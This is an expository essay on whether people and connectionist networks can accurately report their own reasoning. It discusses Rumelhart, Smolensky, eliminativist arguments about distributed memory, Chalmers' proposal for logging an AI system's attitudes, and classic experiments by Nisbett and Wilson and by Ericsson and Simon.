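If reports come from activation patterns, they depend on which patterns a person can notice. Rumelhart and colleagues tentatively proposed, "for the sake of concreteness", that the activity of one large group of units, averaged over a few hundred milliseconds, determines the contents of consciousness. The network settles in a few tenths of a second, then stays in much the same state for about half a second. The stable states therefore contribute most to the average, and on this proposal consciousness consists of a sequence of interpretations, usually one at a time.

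On these figures, someone who thought of an oven would become aware of a kitchen without being aware that the sink had come before the toaster. If settling was unusually slow, the average would cover a changing series of patterns, and the chapter predicts that the person would have a "fuzzy" or unclear impression. They might report that something was happening, but the report would still reveal little about what the units were doing.

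The proposal also suggests which tasks people should be able to describe step by step. An event shorter than about half a second is essentially one parallel process. A task that takes several seconds involves a series of stable states, which a person could report in order. The chapter's example is multiplying 343 by 822. Few people can see the answer at once, but they can write one number under the other and see that the first digit to write is a 6. Once the 6 is on the page, they can see what to do next. Somebody who works this way can describe what they wrote at each step but not how they saw that a 6 belonged there, because that happened within a single episode of settling.

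People can also do simple multiplications in their heads, but Rumelhart and colleagues suspect that they mostly do so by imagining the written version. If so, the steps a person reports in mental arithmetic are real steps in a procedure learned on paper. The woman who adds 4 and 3 by counting could report 5 and 6 for the same reason she could report a column of figures. As in ACT*, she would have no access to the process that made 6 follow 5.

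Talking about one's thinking may change it. In the chapter's account of inner speech, a person puts an interpretation into words and then processes those words as a new input. The words capture only some aspects of an interpretation that may be much richer, and the next state depends partly on which aspects were emphasised. Someone who comments aloud while thinking could therefore describe each state accurately and still follow a different line of thought from the one they would have followed in silence.

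The philosophers O'Brien and Opie went further in *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience* (1999) and identified conscious experience with the brain's explicit representation of information, by which they mean stable patterns of activity in its networks. They call this a vehicle theory because it explains consciousness by the nature of the representations themselves, whereas a process theory explains it by what the brain does with them. The 1986 proposal allows stable patterns outside the group of units that determines consciousness, but O'Brien and Opie hold that every stable pattern is experienced.

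Mangan, in *What's new here?*, objected that O'Brien and Opie's view rules out any network that settles fully without consciousness. Networks generally provide the most information once they have settled, so O'Brien and Opie have to claim that unconscious processes in the brain lack this advantage. Mangan found no evidence for this in their article. He also preferred theories that allow people to be conscious of a network that is still settling. His objection is serious, but it rests on what modellers generally assume about unconscious networks, not on measurements of the brain. Even if O'Brien and Opie are right, an experienced pattern can lead to a report only if it can influence the units that control speech.

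### No inspector inside the network

Such a route does not have to involve one part of the network examining another. Suppose the dresser unit has links to units that control speech, and when it comes on they produce the word "dresser". The network then names a dresser without representing that it is thinking about one. Lindsey's imagined model does the same with love when it finishes "I am thinking about" with "love".

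McClelland and Cleeremans (2009), in *Connectionist Models*, argue that in connectionist systems generally, activity in one part of a network influences the units connected to it, but no part inspects the activation patterns or weights in another. A modeller could add units that compare two activation patterns and others that report how similar they are, but networks can work without them, and most do not have them.

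This exception covers only activation patterns. McClelland and Cleeremans write that connection weights are generally assumed to be "completely inaccessible to any form of inspection". This is an assumption of the models, not a finding about brains. An engineer can print out every weight in a simulated network, but that doesn't give the network itself access to them. Within the network, the knowledge in a weight shows up only through its effect on activity. McClelland and Cleeremans also quote Clark and Karmiloff-Smith, who say that such networks have no way of their own to analyse their activity.

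McClelland and Cleeremans contrast the knowledge in a network's weights with symbolic systems, in which knowledge cannot affect behaviour unless a processor accesses it. They conclude that symbolic knowledge always seems to be at least potentially explicit. This description fits ACT*'s declarative facts much better than its production rules. Like a network's weights, the rules guide behaviour without being available to the process that produces speech, so for self-reports the two are more alike than the contrast suggests.

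The two theories differ more over memory. ACT-R stores a completed goal as a chunk that it can retrieve later. Most connectionist models store no copy of a past activation pattern, only small weight changes that may let the network rebuild the pattern, or something like it, from a partial cue. In a connectionist account, if someone is asked an hour later how they reached a conclusion, the network builds a new pattern to answer the question. The answer could still be right, although the weights may have changed since the conclusion was reached.

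The nearest thing to ACT*'s working memory is a pattern that the network keeps active. McClelland and Cleeremans cite O'Reilly and Munakata's distinction between processing that relies on changing the weights and processing that relies on maintaining and updating active representations. O'Reilly and Munakata speculate that the frontal cortex specialises in the second kind, which is faster and more flexible. McClelland and Cleeremans suggest that patterns are more likely to become conscious if they are stable and control processes emphasise them. A person would therefore be more likely to report a goal they keep in mind than a pattern that is active only briefly before a decision.

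The 1986 chapter also describes a network with an internal model of the world rather than of its own processing. One part of the system receives a situation and settles on an action, and a second part receives the action and predicts what will happen next. The system can simulate a game by feeding the predictions back as inputs, and Rumelhart and colleagues built a version that "imagines" playing tic-tac-toe. A player with such a system could report which moves they had considered and what they expected the opponent to do. They could not use the second part to explain why the first part had chosen those moves, because the second part predicts the next board position without representing the first part's weights.

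### Smolensky's two processors

Connectionists need to explain how people sometimes follow rules that they can state. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) divides mental work between a conscious rule interpreter and an intuitive processor. The rule interpreter carries out instructions stated in words, such as a recipe or a method taught in a physics class. People can share such instructions and check whether somebody has followed them, and beginners can use them. The intuitive processor handles perception, practised movement, fluent speech and nearly all skilled performance.

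Smolensky proposed that the conscious rule interpreter and the intuitive processor run on the same network. If they were separate machines, he would have to explain how they communicate and how a skill passes from one to the other. Suppose a student has memorised "If you know the voltage and the resistance, divide the first by the second to get the current". The network can reproduce this sentence as an activation pattern. A problem that gives the voltage and the resistance activates part of the pattern, and the connections restore the rest. The student then uses their ability to understand language to carry out the second half of the sentence.

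Smolensky acknowledged that this was a sketch. Connectionists could not yet build networks that represented and carried out verbal instructions in this way, and most of their models did not use rule interpretation. He said that he was formulating a view, not arguing for its scientific merits, and he expected a substantial empirical assessment to be at least a decade away.

The student's memorised sentence is an example of what Smolensky calls S-knowledge, which the network can apply only one rule at a time. A person can acquire it quickly, sometimes just by reciting it. P-knowledge consists of connections that turn inputs directly into outputs and satisfy many constraints at once. It takes a lot of experience to develop, because each connection must work with thousands of others in many contexts. Both kinds are in the connections, but only S-knowledge produces an activation pattern that explicitly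 represents a rule.

In hypothesis (17), Smolensky proposes that the contents of consciousness reflect only the large-scale structure of activity, meaning patterns that extend over large regions of the network and remain stable for a relatively long time. He presents this as a necessary but not sufficient condition, so a large, stable pattern could still be unconscious.

He uses the hypothesis to explain why people lose awareness of what they are doing as they become experts. A beginner has to keep the pattern for a rule active long enough to carry it out, which makes it stable enough to become conscious. Each time the beginner solves a problem, the network's ordinary learning procedures adjust the connections that lead directly from problem to answer. Eventually these connections produce the answer before the slower, rule-following process has restored even the first rule, so the expert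 has no stable pattern to be conscious of.

At intermediate levels of practice, the direct connections finish some steps in time, and the rules handle the rest. A learner should therefore be able to describe only the steps that still need a rule. These partial reports would be a fairly good guide to where the learner still relies on instructions, though they might look like carelessness or poor memory.

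ACT* also predicts that knowledge compilation makes reports sparser with practice. The fact that Anderson's geometry student stopped rehearsing the postulate aloud therefore does not show whether practice gave him a new rule, as in ACT*, or connections that work without one, as in Smolensky's account. In both theories, experts keep what they memorised as beginners, so they may still recite a rule that no longer produces their answers, as Mary's friend could still recite her number.

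Even a beginning student who consciously follows a rule can report only part of what happened. In Smolensky's system, the choice of rule is itself intuitive, because the network restores whichever stored rule best matches the situation. The student could truthfully say "I divided the voltage by the resistance because that's the rule I learned", but could not say why that rule came to mind, just as the person who saw the cube facing left could not say why they saw it that way.

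### Whether a guess could be exactly right

The rules of ACT* and the weights of a network seem to be hidden in much the same way, but they differ in whether a person who cannot observe the process could still describe it correctly.

In Anderson's addition example, one production rule adds the next digit to a one-digit running total. The person doing the sum has the concepts of a digit, a column and a running total, so if they guess "when the total has one digit, I just add the next number to it", they could be exactly right. Smolensky treats this as typical of theories like Anderson's, in which an expert's rules are compiled from a beginner's and so use essentially the same concepts. But ACT* also gives its rules numerical strengths, and the guess doesn't explain why this rule acted before its competitors.

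Smolensky rejects that assumption for intuitive processing. He holds that a complete, formal and precise description is generally possible only at the level of individual units, which do not stand for the concepts that people consciously use. In Rumelhart and McClelland's model of how children learn the past tense, for example, the units represent features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", which very few children who use the past tense could describe.

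Children often say "went" at first, later say "goed", and then return to "went". A rule-based theory can explain "goed" much as ACT* explains "mans", by a general rule that temporarily overrides the exception. Smolensky explains it by changes in connection strength. A young child knows few verbs, many of them irregular, so modest connections are enough to produce "went". As the child learns more regular verbs, strong new connections favoring "-ed" outweigh the old ones. If the child explained "goed" by saying "you add -ed", that could be exactly right under the rule-based theory, but under Smolensky's it would only roughly summarize what many connections do together.

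A summary of a network's processing can still be useful. Smolensky describes a network that answers questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistor increases. Its builders put in the knowledge by hand. They spread Ohm's law (voltage equals current times resistance) over many units that each encode one permissible combination of changes in current, voltage and resistance, instead of writing it in as a rule. The units change their values hundreds of times before the network reaches an answer. At a coarser scale, the network settles one part of the solution after another, in nearly the same order as a program that applies explicit rules.

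Given unlimited time, the network will always solve a problem that has a single correct answer. A person whose intuition worked like this might say "I used Ohm's law, first for the current and then for the voltage". Under those ideal conditions, the explanation would correctly predict every answer and get the order of the main steps nearly right. But the network can break Ohm's law if it has too little time or receives contradictory information, because the law is only the combined effect of many small constraints, and the others can outweigh any one of them. An experimenter would have to use hurried or contradictory problems to find out whether a person's "I used Ohm's law" describes a rule or sums up a network of this kind, because the two would look the same on ordinary problems.

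Ordinary words describe the network's contents imprecisely, as well as its processes. In Smolensky's example, the pattern for a cup of coffee includes a part that represents the coffee, with features such as brown liquid touching porcelain. In the pattern for a can of coffee, the corresponding part is different. The two parts overlap enough for the network to treat them alike in most respects, but no single pattern means "coffee" everywhere. When a person says they were thinking of coffee, they name a family of related patterns and leave out whatever was specific to the one active at the time.

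This contrast between Smolensky's theory and ACT* doesn't hold for all connectionist and symbolic theories. In a commentary published with the article, the philosophers Louise Antony and Joseph Levine pointed out that many symbolic theories also use elements that people cannot find by introspection, such as the units of sound in phonology. Some connectionists also build networks in which each unit stands for an ordinary concept. A person whose mind was a symbolic system could therefore be unable to describe its processing, while a network's processing could be fairly easy to describe.

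The difference would matter most to someone trying to improve people's reports. If ACT* is right, a psychologist could work out from a student's errors and response times that the student adds digits by a particular rule, and then tell the student the rule. The student would still be unable to observe the rule but could now describe it word for word. If Smolensky is right about intuition, the psychologist would have no such rule to state. A complete description would be a long list of weights and activity levels, and even a student who memorised it would need a rough summary to explain the answer to anyone else.

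## Whether a report about beliefs and rules can be true of a distributed network

A person who says "I went because I believed it would help" is claiming that this belief caused the action and that their other beliefs, including some that would have led to the same action, did not. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argue that if human memory works like certain connectionist networks, no such claim can be true.

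### Alice goes to her office

Their main example is Alice, who has two reasons to go to her office. She wants to send some emails, which she believes she can do from there, and she wants to talk to her research assistant, who she believes will be in. In everyday thinking, she might have gone for either reason or both, and there is usually a fact about which it was. Perhaps she went only to see her assistant that day, although she would have gone just to send the emails if she hadn't wanted to see him.

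The first premise is that everyday explanation depends on what Ramsey and colleagues call propositional modularity, which combines three claims about beliefs and desires. They are separate, so someone can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. They have meanings, which people use to predict what others will think and do. And each can cause behaviour on one occasion and have no effect on another.

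The claim about separateness needs qualifying, because beliefs seldom come and go strictly one at a time. Egan (1995) points out in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that if Henry forgets he has unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he has unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone. The qualification doesn't affect Alice's case, because her two reasons have little to do with each other.

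Ramsey and colleagues count production-rule models, including Anderson's, among those that fit the first premise. In ACT*, particular facts are in working memory and a particular rule acts, so Alice's explanation could be true even though she could not check it by inspecting the rule.

The second premise is that some networks have no separate part for each proposition. Ramsey and colleagues trained one, Network A, to judge 16 propositions about animals, ten of them true and six false. It had 16 input units, four hidden units, and one output unit. They coded each proposition as a string of ones and zeros. "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111, with the first half standing for dogs and the second for fur. Training adjusted the weights until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network then correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected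 "Cats have scales", neither of which was in the training set.

Network B was trained in the same way as Network A, but with a seventeenth proposition, "Fish have eggs". If a memory stored each fact separately, adding one would leave the others unchanged. But Networks A and B differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to fish having eggs. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because two networks trained on identical propositions can also end up with different weights if their starting weights differ. A better test would have added the proposition to the finished Network A and tracked the changes.

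Still, every judgment in Network A draws on many weights, and each weight helps store many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur contributed to a particular judgment. If Alice's memory worked this way, it would make no sense to ask for which reason she went to the office.

From this, Ramsey and colleagues derive a conditional form of eliminativism, the view that beliefs and desires do not exist. If the best theory of human memory turns out to be a network of this kind, then beliefs will turn out not to exist, like phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. The networks must store information in a widely distributed way, have hidden units that don't stand for anything in particular, and be theories of thinking itself, not of how the brain implements some other theory. They take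 no position on whether human memory is like this.

### Finding the reason that acted

Egan objects that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. A network may have no separate part for a proposition, but a representation spread over many units can still have effects. She compares beliefs to the gene responsible for sickle cell anaemia. The gene's complex chemical structure may have no special significance in biochemistry, but geneticists are still right to say the gene causes the disease.

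Her reply shows that scattered beliefs could be causes. Alice's explanation requires something more, because it picks out one of two scattered reasons.

The philosopher Andy Clark proposed that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Somebody who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing that there had been a crash, but would have dialled without believing that cats have fur. Applying this test does not require finding either belief in the network.

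Stich (1991), in *Do True Believers Exist?*, replied that the test fails when a person has a second belief that could have led to the same conclusion. His example is Inspector Clouseau, who knows that the butler claims to have stayed at the village hotel and returned on the morning train, but also that the hotel is closed and the train no longer runs. Suppose Clouseau concludes from the train alone that the butler is lying. Without his belief about the train, he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train was not a cause, and the same problem arises for Alice's reasons.

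Another approach is to perturb the network and see what changes. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, focus on the assumption that when the units and connections that store one representation are active, every other representation stored in them must be active too. As a counterexample, they built what Egan describes as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation.

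An invented network shows how such a counterexample could work. Two units feed a third, which sends Alice to her office if its total input is above 1. The thought of her emails is the pattern (1, 1) over the first two units, and the thought of her assistant is (1, −1). A modeller links the emails to going with a strength of 2 and the assistant to going with a strength of 1, by adding the two patterns in those proportions to get the weights:

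$$2\,(1, 1) + 1\,(1, -1) = (3, 1)$$

Each weight now helps to store both links. But the modeller can remove one link by subtracting its share from both weights.

| Alice is thinking of | Total with both links | Total without the email link | Total without the assistant link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her emails | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Her assistant | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 6 | 2 | 4 |

When Alice is thinking only of her emails, removing the assistant link changes both weights but leaves the total at 4. "I went because of my emails" is then true, even though the weights that carried the signal also store the assistant link. When she is thinking of both her emails and the assistant, she still goes if the modeller removes either link alone, so by Clark's test neither was a cause. But both contributed, because removing either one lowers the total. Perturbing the network can therefore reveal more than asking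 whether she would have gone anyway.

A defender of Ramsey and colleagues could reply that this network only looks distributed, because it has two separate parts when described by how much of each pattern is present instead of by the activity of each unit. The example also depends on the two patterns not overlapping. Suppose the thought of the assistant were (1, 0) instead. The weights would be 3 and 2, and the thought of the emails alone would give a total of 5, of which 1 came from the assistant link. Alice's explanation would then leave out a fifth of what moved her. In a network with thousands of overlapping links, a complete explanation might have to list hundreds of small contributions, and "because of my emails" might be only roughly true, or not true at all.

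The difficulty arises because the links overlap, not because each one is spread over several weights. Haybron (2000) makes a similar point in *The causal and explanatory role of information stored in connectionist networks*, arguing that if there is a problem with explaining a network's behaviour by selected information stored in it, the cause is superposition, the storage of many items in the same weights. If each of Alice's two reasons had its own hundred weights, both would still be distributed, but a modeller could easily see which one had affected her behaviour.

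So Ramsey and colleagues have not shown that every distributed network makes Alice's question meaningless. They concede that their argument would be seriously undermined if someone found that networks like theirs store propositions separately in some hidden way, but they leave it to critics to show that this is likely. That was reasonable for Network A, but any other network would have to be examined to see whether it stores propositions separately.

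### Passing thoughts and lasting beliefs

One could treat the activation pattern over a network's hidden units as a belief. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", for instance, its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Ramsey and colleagues object that beliefs last, whereas an activation pattern disappears as soon as the network processes something else. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, probably without thinking about it today.

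Clark also looked for beliefs in higher-level groupings of activity, so that many slightly different patterns could count as the same state. This could help explain what two networks with different weights have in common. But grouping the patterns doesn't make them last longer, so the objection about kangaroos still applies. In a separate paper, *Reply to Clark and Smolensky*, Stich and Ted Warfield responded to both men's attempts to find beliefs in connectionist minds.

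The objection matters less for Alice's explanation than for a general theory of belief, because she is explaining something she did on one occasion, and a passing thought could have caused it. Egan suggests that the network's connection strengths and learning history would explain the beliefs a person holds for years, while its current activity would explain the ones that affect what the person is doing now. She adds that theories based on stored symbols also have trouble with lasting beliefs, since no memory could hold a separate symbol for everything a person believes.

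Other critics suggested that a lasting belief is a disposition to produce a certain pattern, much as sugar is disposed to dissolve even when dry. Ramsey and colleagues replied that in a network like theirs, the dispositions to produce different patterns can't be separated, so one can't be active while another is inactive. The invented network shows that dispositions stored in the same weights are sometimes separable, but it was designed to make them separable.

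### What believers have in common

Ramsey and colleagues also argue that a network has no counterpart to a generalization about people who share a belief. Psychologists expect people who hear that a policeman arrested a hippie to remember it, and they treat remembering it as a shared property that supports predictions. Philosophers call such a property projectable. Countless networks could store the information that dogs have fur, but Ramsey and colleagues hold that these networks share no projectable property that a connectionist could describe.

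In 1995 Smolensky argued that beliefs can be projectable properties of networks. The invented network gives an idea of what such a property could look like. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the thought of the emails sends Alice to her office whenever

$$w_1 + w_2 > 1$$

The weights (3, 1) meet this condition, and so do (2, 2) and infinitely many others. These pairs look quite different individually, but a modeller can state what they have in common without mentioning emails. Hidden units would make the condition more complicated, but there would still be one. For the condition to be projectable, however, the networks that meet it would also have to be alike in ways that an inequality alone doesn't guarantee, such as how easily they forget the link or what they infer from it.

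If such a property exists, it belongs to the weights taken together, at what Smolensky calls the subconceptual level, below the level of everyday concepts.

### Whether everyday explanation needs separate parts

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's view challenges the first premise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Connectionism*, he accepts that the brain works in a broadly connectionist way, but thinks we can't do without talk of beliefs and desires because it reveals patterns in behaviour that a neurological description would miss. For example, someone playing chess against a computer will do better by treating it as an opponent who wants to win than by working through its circuits. Stich notes that, on the kind of account Dennett often seems to endorse, if a creature behaves appropriately, no discovery about its inner mechanisms could show that it has no beliefs.

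On such an account, "I went because of my emails" can be true if it fits what Alice does. If she arrives, finds that her assistant is away and goes straight home without opening her emails, her explanation fits badly. If she never does anything that favours one reason over the other, there may be no fact about which one she acted on. A colleague who watched her could judge her reason as well as she could, so her report would give little information that only she could provide.

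A report that a system used a rule can mean that its answers follow the rule or that a stored statement of the rule produced them. Smolensky's circuit network obeys Ohm's law under ideal conditions but does not store it as a rule, so "I used Ohm's law" would be true only in the first sense. "I carried the 1" is ambiguous in the same way when it comes from a language model that adds by several parallel paths. Anyone who wants to know how the system reached its answer needs the second sense.

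Egan also denies that everyday psychology implies anything about how beliefs are built, but she still treats them as inner causes. This seems closer to what people mean. Most people would accept that Alice could be mistaken about her reason even if nothing she did ever revealed the mistake.

By 1991 Stich himself doubted that the argument could show that beliefs don't exist. A badly mistaken theory may describe things that exist, as early astronomy did with the planets, or things that don't, such as phlogiston. Deciding which is true of beliefs would require a theory of what words refer to when the theory behind them is mistaken, and Stich had come to think that no such theory was correct. He suspected that eliminativism was neither true nor false. Even if beliefs exist, Alice's explanation would remain in doubt, because she could have both beliefs without there being any fact about which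 one made her go.

### Logging a system's reasons

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers treats reading beliefs and desires from a network as a research problem. He proposes "thought logging", in which a separate system would receive the details of an AI system's computation, perhaps with facts about the AI's surroundings, and list the AI's current beliefs, desires and similar attitudes over time. He calls this highly nontrivial and notes that only piecemeal versions exist for people, based mostly on behaviour.

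A thought log for Alice would list both of her reasons without showing which one she acted on. Chalmers also describes reason logging, which would help ordinary people understand a system, and mechanism logging, which would identify the internal mechanisms responsible for an attitude. These come closer to what Alice's explanation claims. But a log could identify her emails as the reason only if they had a distinct causal role in the network, which Ramsey and colleagues deny for networks like theirs. If a reason log did this and perturbing the network confirmed it, that would be good evidence against their claim for that network.

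Such a log would come from outside the system, so it could establish that a report was true without showing that the system had access to the fact. Suppose a modeller adds a speech unit to the invented network that produces "because of my emails" whenever Alice goes to her office. The report is true on days when she goes only because of the emails and false on days when she goes only because of the assistant. Even when it is true, the report isn't grounded, because the unit would have produced the same words whatever the reason. A better-connected speech unit could fix this if there is a fact about which reason led her to go. If there is no such fact, no amount of introspective access would make the report true.

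## Experiments on people's reports of their steps and reasons

To check whether someone's stated reason is the real one, an experimenter must find out what influenced the person without asking them. The usual method is to change one feature of a situation for some people and not for others, see whether the two groups choose differently, and compare the result with the reasons people give.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

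In a study reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), interviewers in a shop asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position might have affected them, virtually everyone denied it. In a similar study, 378 people chose among four different nightgowns and also favoured the one on the far right.

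The researchers found this effect by accident, after failing to influence people through the smell of the garments. They suspect that shoppers put off choosing the first things they see. They also acknowledge that some people may have denied that position influenced them to avoid looking silly.

On their account, the shoppers answered by judging which reasons for liking a pair of stockings were plausible. Knit, sheerness and weave are plausible reasons, but position on the table is not. Someone who had never seen the stockings could have given the same answers.

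*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have drawn the wrong lesson from the stocking study because they misidentify what introspection is supposed to reveal. Suppose a shopper says "I chose this pair because it felt softest". She may be right about how the pair felt to her, and even that she chose it for that reason, without knowing that its position had made it feel softer. People in the study missed the influence of position, but some of what they said about their choice may still have been true.

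In other experiments by Nisbett and Wilson, people overlooked influences on their responses or reported influences that had no detectable effect. In one, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later named a detergent. Across eight such tests, the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason, preferring explanations such as "Tide is the best-known detergent". In another experiment, some people watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% said it had lowered at least one rating.

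### Products and processes

Nisbett and Wilson concluded from these and many earlier studies that people may have "little or no direct introspective access to higher order cognitive processes", such as those behind judgments, choices and solutions to problems. But they accepted that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and what they plan to do, usually better than an observer could. People can also report the intermediate results of their thinking.

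An acquaintance told Nisbett and Wilson that he knew exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name, because he had first thought of his uncle's last name, which was the same. They replied that he still could not say how he had remembered his uncle's name. Similarly, the woman who reports 5 and 6 on the way to 7 cannot say how those numbers came to mind.

They also held that a correct explanation is not evidence of introspective access. If a stranger hits you and you say that this is why you dislike him, you are surely right, but anyone else could have given the same explanation.

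Their evidence doesn't support the strongest reading of this conclusion. They acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they themselves were poor at predicting which features would matter. They also acknowledged that people might do better if an experimenter interrupted them in the middle of a process or coached them to pay attention to it.

### A job applicant who spilled her coffee

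If people explain themselves by applying general theories, observers with the same theories should explain them just as well. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. They varied whether the file said that the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether participants expected to meet her. Participants rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how much each of the five factors had affected each rating. Observers who had not read the file guessed how such factors would affect their own ratings.

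The actual effect of a factor was the difference in average ratings between participants who had encountered it and those who had not. Nisbett and Wilson report these correlations across the five factors:

| Rating | Participants' reports with observers' guesses | Participants' reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
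| How much they liked her | 0.89 | −0.31 |

Participants shared clear ideas about how to judge intelligence, and they were very accurate about what had affected their ratings of it. But observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. For the other ratings, neither group had much idea what had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. This standard is close to the privileged self-access that Song and colleagues require of language models.

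The correlations are less informative than they look, because each one rests on only five pairs of averages. If we treat the five factors as a sample, a correlation of 0.14 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.85 to 0.91. Averages also can't show whether the individuals who reported being influenced by the spilled coffee were the ones it had influenced. In 1978 the psychologists Smith and Miller criticised the statistical tests in this and other studies. They reanalysed the job-applicant data and found clear evidence that participants had access to their mental processes. They also objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and suggested asking under what conditions people have access instead of whether they have it.

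Agreement with observers also doesn't prove that participants lacked access, because two people can agree when both are guessing, or when one remembers what happened and the other guesses well. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that using this agreement as evidence confounds the test. It also finds that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that their own data don't hold up under an analysis of demand characteristics, the cues that tell participants what an experimenter expects.

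### What people can say while they think

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) started from a model of how people produce reports. In this model, people hold whatever they are attending to in short-term memory, which has room for perhaps four familiar items, and they can put it into words. Some of this also reaches long-term memory, and they may be able to retrieve it later. If they never attended to something, they can only infer it.

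When somebody adds 3 and 4, short-term memory might hold "3", "4", "plus" and "7". Ericsson and Simon assumed that adults look up such sums in long-term memory, so there would be nothing else to report. When somebody multiplies 17 by 45, short-term memory might also hold the carried 3 and the intermediate product, 315. If Uittenhove and colleagues are right that adults add small numbers by counting very quickly, Ericsson and Simon were wrong about the process. But their model would still predict the same report, because they expected short-term memory to record only steps that last a second or two.

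Ericsson and Simon, much like Anderson, compare the effect of practice to running a compiled program instead of an interpreted one, so that the intermediate steps no longer pass through short-term memory. They also say it makes no real difference to their model whether short-term memory is a separate store or, as in Anderson's 1976 theory, the active part of a single memory.

ACT* therefore agrees with Ericsson and Simon's model about which information people can report and why they can report less of it after practice. This agreement only weakly supports ACT* in particular, because Ericsson and Simon deliberately used only assumptions that most information-processing theories shared. Their model doesn't require a practised skill to consist of production rules.

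The model distinguishes three levels of verbalization, according to how much work a person has to do to produce the words:

| Level | What the person does | Example | Predicted effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says aloud what is already in verbal form | Saying "315" during a multiplication | None |
| 2 | Puts something non-verbal into words | Naming the shape and colour of a figure | May slow it down |
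| 3 | Selects, infers or explains | Giving a reason for each move in a puzzle | May change how the person does it |

Karpf's 1973 experiment fits the prediction for the second level. Forty people thought aloud while learning to tell pairs of letters apart by features such as size and colour, and 20 worked in silence. The two groups solved about the same number of problems, but those who thought aloud took about 50% longer.

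Gagné and Smith's 1962 experiment with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, illustrates the third level. People who were asked to give a reason for every move solved the practice puzzles in fewer moves than the others and did better on a harder one afterwards. The request seems to have made them plan more carefully, so at least some of the reasons they gave might never have occurred to them if nobody had asked. Similarly, a 2011 meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best found that simply thinking aloud had almost no effect on people's performance, whereas describing or explaining their thoughts tended to improve it.

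People could perform normally while thinking aloud and still say things that had nothing to do with what they were doing. Verplanck and Oskamp claimed to have found a gap of this kind. Their participants sorted illustrated cards into two piles and stated the rule they were using. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, people sorted 71.8% of the cards correctly but stated a correct or closely related rule on only 48.4% of the trials. Dulany and O'Connell pointed out that someone who is guessing will still get half the cards right. If people know the answer on a proportion $k$ of the trials and guess on the rest, then

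$$k + \frac{1-k}{2} = 0.718$$

which gives $k = 0.436$, close to the 48.4% of trials on which they stated such a rule. When Dulany and O'Connell repeated the experiment, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

Reports made while thinking can still be incomplete. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's warning that such a record is fairly reliable for what it contains but not for what it omits. Anderson's geometry students, for example, may have checked the givens without saying so.

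### Why "why" questions go wrong

Participants can often answer a question asked after a task without remembering anything about how they did it. A participant who answers "Yes" to "Did you use any subgoals?" may simply be agreeing that a sensible person would have. Ericsson and Simon regard an unprompted mention of a particular subgoal as much better evidence.

They think that the experimenters in many of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed practically invited people to theorise. In an experiment by Nisbett and Schachter, some participants took a dummy pill that would supposedly cause palpitations and trembling. They then tolerated four times as much electric current as people who had no pill to blame for these symptoms. An experimenter told them that they had taken more shock than average and asked why they supposed this was. A typical participant said he had built radios when he was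 13 or 14 and might have got used to shocks. He could not have known from his memory of the experiment why he differed from the average, because he had never compared himself with anyone. Similarly, the woman who read about the spilled coffee never read the version of the file without it, so she had no memory of how she would have rated the applicant in that case.

The researchers disagree about whether delay was also a cause. Nisbett and Wilson say that they and others usually asked people immediately, often within seconds. Ericsson and Simon say that in most of the studies too much time had passed for the relevant information to remain in short-term memory. Both could be right, because a few seconds of thinking about something else can displace that information.

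Ericsson and Simon also read one of the classic experiments differently. In 1931 Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to reach both at once. When they got stuck, he casually set one of the cords swinging. Most then solved the problem within 45 seconds by tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third said the hint had helped. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned the hint. Those who didn't mention it had experienced the solution as arriving all at once, so they may have attended to the hint too briefly to remember it.

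This explanation doesn't cover all of Maier's findings. Before setting the cord swinging, he gave some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said the useless hint had helped and denied that the swinging cord had played any part. They correctly remembered the twirling weight but were wrong about its effect, as Nisbett and Wilson would predict.

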